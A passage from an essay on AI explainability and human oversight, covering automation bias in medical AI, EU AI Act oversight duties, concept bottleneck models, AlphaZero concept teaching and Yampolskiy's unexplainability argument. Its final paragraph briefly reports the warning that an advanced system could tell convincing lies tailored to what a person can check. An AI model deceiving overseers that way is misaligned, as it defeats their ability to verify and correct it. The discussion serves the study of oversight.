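The radiologists had some reason for their trust. A system that is wrong 30% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time, so the first ten suggestions, all correct, gave about 5 bits of evidence for a perfect system over one with that error rate. Their trust was based on a record of success, which the argument from reliability allows, but the record was short and the experimenters had arranged it. The system was also wrong far more often than those in clinical use, so the table shows that radiologists can be misled but doesn't measure how often this happens in hospitals.

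A program can also mislead people when it misses something. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reports, ten British screening readers each read 60 mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. An explanation would have helped little here, because the program had detected nothing to explain.

Even when a system's decision can be explained, the explanation doesn't always help people judge how much to trust the system. *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, by Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, cites research in which explanations led people to rely on a system too much or too little. It also gives an example where an explanation should help. A program for evaluating teachers reported that one teacher's quality had changed dramatically within a year. The program used only students'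 test scores, and a school that had known this could have trusted it less.

People have to read an explanation correctly to use it in this way. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists put too much trust in two common interpretability tools, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. One tool gave an approximate explanation using SHAP values, and the other gave a faithful one by displaying a model that was itself additive, so people can misread both kinds.

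Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In the appendicitis example, the physician and the program together would get fewer than 90 patients right. Adding explanations made no clear difference. The pairs tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, perhaps because such people can better tell when to override it.

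Newer language models have not obviously solved this problem. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, compared with 74% for those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Newer models have replaced GPT-4, but physicians would not learn when to accept a model's advice just because it was more accurate. Sánchez suggests that physicians benefit more from AI when its advice takes less effort to check. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, whereas checking a fluently argued diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. No trial has tested this idea, but it would explain why AI has helped physicians more with images than with open-ended diagnosis.

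### What the law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate to the system, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
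- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output, in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

The Act does not require overseers to follow the calculation. The radiologists in the Swedish trial knew what the scores meant and were free to overrule them, so they met several of these conditions without knowing how the network worked.

These duties are not yet in force. Sánchez explains that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including programs that assess people's credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including most AI medical devices.

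The duty to stay aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself. Sánchez describes a 2026 trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI. Those who received language-model advice with deliberate errors still reasoned worse than those who received sound advice. The training was not enough to prevent this, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because every participant had received it.

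An overseer also needs the skill to recognize a wrong answer, and she may lose it if the program does most of the work. Sánchez reports that when experienced physicians at four Polish clinics examined patients without AI, they found bowel growths in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only two three-month periods and did not assign clinics at random, so differences between the patients may explain the drop.

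Sánchez proposes that hospitals record how often clinicians override a program, but warns that the number is hard to interpret. If physicians never override it, they may be approving its advice without reading it, or the program may be excellent. In the Swedish trial, readers declined to recall about six in ten of the women with the highest scores. To judge whether the readers' reliance on the program was calibrated, a hospital would have to follow those women and count how many turned out to have cancer.

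## Whether the gap can be narrowed

A hospital can follow up patients to learn whether its radiologists overrule a program in the right cases, but this doesn't make the program easier to understand. Developers can make it easier to understand by building it from concepts people already have. Alternatively, people can learn the concepts the program has found, though they may have to invent words for those that don't have one.

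### Building with human concepts

In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models, which make predictions in two stages. In one example, a network estimates features that physicians use, such as bone spurs, from a knee X-ray. A separate model then uses only these estimates to predict how severe the patient's arthritis is.

Suppose this model adds 3 points for bone spurs and 2 for a narrowed joint, and reports severe arthritis at 4 points or more. The network finds both, so the total is 5. A physician looks at the X-ray, decides that the apparent spur is only a shadow, and changes the entry for bone spurs to "absent". The total falls to 2, so the model no longer reports severe arthritis. She does not need to know how the network reached its answer about the spur, because she can check for one herself.

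Koh and colleagues found that these models were about as accurate as ordinary networks on knee X-rays and photographs of birds, and that correcting the concepts the models got wrong made them more accurate. The main drawback is that somebody has to choose the concepts beforehand and label the training pictures for each one.

A model's version of a concept may also differ from people's, a doubt raised in research cited by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. The network might estimate 0.71 for one X-ray and 0.74 for another. A physician would read both numbers as "probably a bone spur", but the model that receives them can use the difference. If X-rays from one hospital tend to get slightly higher numbers, the model could learn to treat 0.74 as a sign of that hospital.

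Additive models and naive Bayes classifiers start from features that already have names. Their designers can correct for overlapping evidence by joining features, as Kononenko did, but the table of combinations grows quickly. Two yes-or-no features have four combinations, which a person can easily check. Four have 16, and ten have 1,024, most of which may never occur in the training data. If Halford's limit of about four interacting variables applies here, people can understand a feature that joins "Hong" and "Kong" but not one that joins all the words of a paragraph copied between emails. Leaving features out keeps the table short but can reduce accuracy, as it did in the EluciDebug experiment.

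All these models depend on people already having the right concepts. Physicians have them for knees, but a chess program that plays better than any person may use concepts that nobody has.

### An endgame expert with a perfect opponent

Michie's group in Glasgow wanted to teach experts concepts that a machine had found. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) describes experiments on chess endings that seemed too complex for anybody to master, including king and two bishops against king and knight. Since 1851, chess books had taught that the side with the knight could draw by reaching a certain position near a corner. In 1983 a table by Kenneth Thompson showed that the side with the bishops nearly always wins, though it can take 66 moves.

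John Roycroft, who edited a magazine about endings, studied this one for over three months using books and a few full-length wins from the table. He then played the bishops against the table from ten positions, winning eight and giving up on two after about 70 moves each. After that, he had unlimited access to the table, which listed the best moves in any position and the number of moves still needed to win. In another test with ten new positions, he won seven and gave up on two, and a mistake in relaying a move spoiled the last.

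Roycroft measured his efficiency by comparing the shortest possible wins with the number of moves he took. It rose from 38% to 51.4%, so the table seems to have made him faster, but it did not help him win more games. The two tests involved only one player and used different positions, so even the gain in speed might have come from practice or easier positions.

Roycroft acquired new concepts, but he had to construct them himself. He called a defending king and knight a "pseudo-fortress" when they stood side by side between two corners, ready to take refuge in either. A "box" was a block of four squares that the two bishops jointly controlled. He also expected players with the bishops to start aiming for the position previously thought to be a draw, because the table had shown how to win from it.

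The group then sent 13 chess masters a 71-move win with a queen against two bishops and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied. One saw no particular phases in the play, and another compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. The third divided the win into phases but doubted they were really there, and wrote, "To teach, we shall devise patterns, real or imaginary."

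An imaginary pattern could still help a player win this ending, because a player doesn't have to find the shortest win, but it would be a poor guide to the table's next move. A lesson can teach people to do a task better without teaching them how a machine does it, or the reverse.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program that combines a deep network with a search through possible moves. It learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its network. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not have.

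They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning something useful with everything irrelevant removed, and assumed that the network represents it as a direction in its activations. Their method had three stages:

1. **Finding candidates.** They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected, and calculated a direction along which the chosen line scored at least as high at every step. For a concept that a player should avoid, the chosen line had to score no higher. They also kept the direction simple by making most of its numbers zero.
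2. **Checking that another program could learn it.** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested whether it chose the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. **Checking that it was new.** They tested whether activations from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the direction better than activations from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

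Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts were kept. Schut and colleagues then recruited four of the world's best chess players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

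| Player (anonymous) | Correct before the lesson | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player saw three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each, so a test had only 12 or 16 puzzles. The fourth player's gain was one puzzle. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero put a bishop on a square where an opposing pawn could drive it away, then retreated it. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the retreat square, which seems to save time. But the pawn's advance weakens the opposing king's defence, and in one variation this makes it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen. After studying the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and gave reasons for it. This was the kind of explanation Berliner and Day had wanted from Thompson. On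 that concept, the grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four plans before the lesson and two out of four afterwards.

Another concept involved giving up material for space, and the player who studied it apparently did not learn it. They found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed the one in another puzzle afterwards. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

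The 2023 account describes no control group of players, so the gains have other possible explanations. The later puzzles may have been easier, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. The players may also have learned something more general, such as distrusting the natural move in an AlphaZero puzzle. Schut and colleagues did test for general learning in the program they used as a student, which improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A similar test with people would give some players a lesson on unrelated positions and swap the early and late puzzles for some players.

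The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), says only that the results "suggest an improvement". Even if the improvement is real, it was seen in four exceptional players, whom the researchers chose partly because such concepts might be just within their reach. A physician might learn from a diagnostic program in the same way, but her patient probably could not.

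Schut and colleagues taught the concepts through examples so that they did not have to name them. They say the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but that phrase alone would give a player little idea what to do.

### Words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose creating new words for such concepts. They argue that useful words are neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would rarely be used, and "thing" conveys almost nothing. They consider a complete account of a network's arithmetic too detailed and a record of only its inputs and outputs too general.

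Researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary. For each word, they trained only the numbers that represent it, using examples of better and worse answers. Users could then include the word in an ordinary request. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good answer, so that people could study which answers the model favoured.

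The words for length and variety give people more control, but people already understood both concepts. The word for a good answer is more relevant to the gap in understanding, but a person who uses it still has to work out what it means from examples. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

They also concede that ordinary language might be able to describe any machine concept, though at great length, which makes their title too strong. But they reply, with good reason, that if people had to describe a house whenever they mentioned one, they could hardly discuss houses and could not form words like "courthouse". A familiar name also saves working memory by turning a complicated idea into a single chunk.

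Hewitt and colleagues disagree with those who hope that larger models will come to share people's concepts without any new words. They think the gap is more likely to widen, because a machine that outperforms people can do things people do not yet know how to do. They also doubt that a complete map of a network would help. Biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system, and this has not been enough to understand it.

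A new word can also keep people from assuming that a network's concept matches the human one. In 2017 OpenAI reported finding a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and the unit became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that what it tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has examined.

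A familiar name for a machine's concept can easily mislead people. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe Cigol, a program that learned rules from examples and could form new concepts along the way. In one session, a user entered two illegal chess positions in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other. The kings were on ranks 4 and 5 in one position and on ranks 5 and 6 in the other. Cigol grouped these two pairs under the label "p39" and prompted the user for a name, and the user typed "adjacent". Anyone who read this name would have assumed that the concept also covered ranks 1 and 2, but at that point it covered only the two pairs.

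Naming concepts by hand is slow, so researchers have also used one language model to describe the units of another. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-4 passages that activated a unit in the older model GPT-2 and had it briefly describe what the unit responded to. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the unit's activations on other text. Only about 1,000 of roughly 307,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more, where 1 means a perfect prediction.

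A description can also fit the passages it was based on and still be wrong about others. Suppose a unit is active in three out of ten passages that mention Canada and in no other passages. The description "mentions of Canada" fits every passage that activates the unit, but a person who used it to predict when the unit is active would be wrong about the other seven. Later in 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions more strictly. Even those with the highest confidence had high error rates, and when the researchers changed the units, they found little or no evidence that the units did what the descriptions said.

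Newer models may describe units better than GPT-4 did, but researchers will still have to test whether a described unit affects the answer at its normal strength. Goodfire's 2026 experiment with Llama's number dials left this uncertain.

### The argument that explanation is impossible

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some decisions of very advanced systems will remain beyond explanation whatever researchers do. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. It is incomprehensible if no person could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of it. His main argument can be set out in four steps:

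1. A large network's decision depends on a vast number of factors, and each contributes something.
2. An explanation that leaves out any of these factors is not completely accurate.
3. An explanation that includes them all is just a copy of the network, which nobody can understand.
4. Some decisions therefore have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible.

The third step assumes that no shorter description is exact. Yampolskiy defends this by pointing out that no compression method can shorten every string of N binary digits without losing information, because there are 2ᴺ such strings and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones. This proves that some strings have no shorter form, but not that trained networks are among them. Training depends on patterns in the data, and patterns make shorter descriptions possible. The small network that adds modulo 113 has thousands of weights,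 but one line of arithmetic gives nearly all its answers.

Yampolskiy adds that a system could limit itself to decisions it can explain, but would then sometimes have to make worse ones. He is right, and Michie and Johnston were willing to accept worse decisions in some cases.

He also suggests that some concepts might require an IQ above 250, higher than anyone has scored. But IQ tests compare people and don't measure how difficult a concept is. People can also work in groups, spend years on a problem and write down their results, so human understanding isn't limited to what one person can grasp at one time.

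Yampolskiy's last argument treats decisions as mathematical statements and explanations as proofs. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But a program reaches a decision in a finite number of steps, and a record of those steps proves that it would reach that decision. Gödel's theorem might rule out a proof that the decision was right, which is different from explaining why the program made it.

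People may still be able to have an adequate explanation even if the main argument succeeds. In Yampolskiy's example, a bank's network uses 100 facts about a loan applicant, and the explanation mentions only one or two. He objects that the others also contributed, and that the decision might have been different without them.

Whether this matters depends on how the evidence is spread. Suppose the bank's evidence adds up to +6 bits for refusal. If changing all the other 98 facts could lower the total by at most 2 bits, the two facts are a sufficient reason for the refusal. The bank can accurately say so, even though all 100 facts contributed. But if changing each of the 100 facts could lower the total by 0.2 bits, a sufficient reason would have to include at least 71 of them.

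In that case, the bank could still truthfully tell the applicant that changing any ten facts would not have reversed the decision. This short explanation is useful if she is wondering whether to pay off her credit card and apply again, but it would not help her much if she suspected discrimination. Similarly, the grandmaster's reasons for the bishop move leave out nearly all of AlphaZero's calculation, but they may be enough for a player to find a similar plan in another game.

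Yampolskiy's argument is much stronger when someone needs a guarantee. An engineer who wants to be sure that a system will never do something dangerous cannot ignore the part she has not explained, because the danger may be there. Yampolskiy also warns that an advanced system could produce convincing lies tailored to what a particular person can follow. A short explanation is then of little use unless someone can check it against the system. A bank can check a claim about one loan by rerunning its program, but reruns cannot cover every situation that a general-purpose system might encounter.
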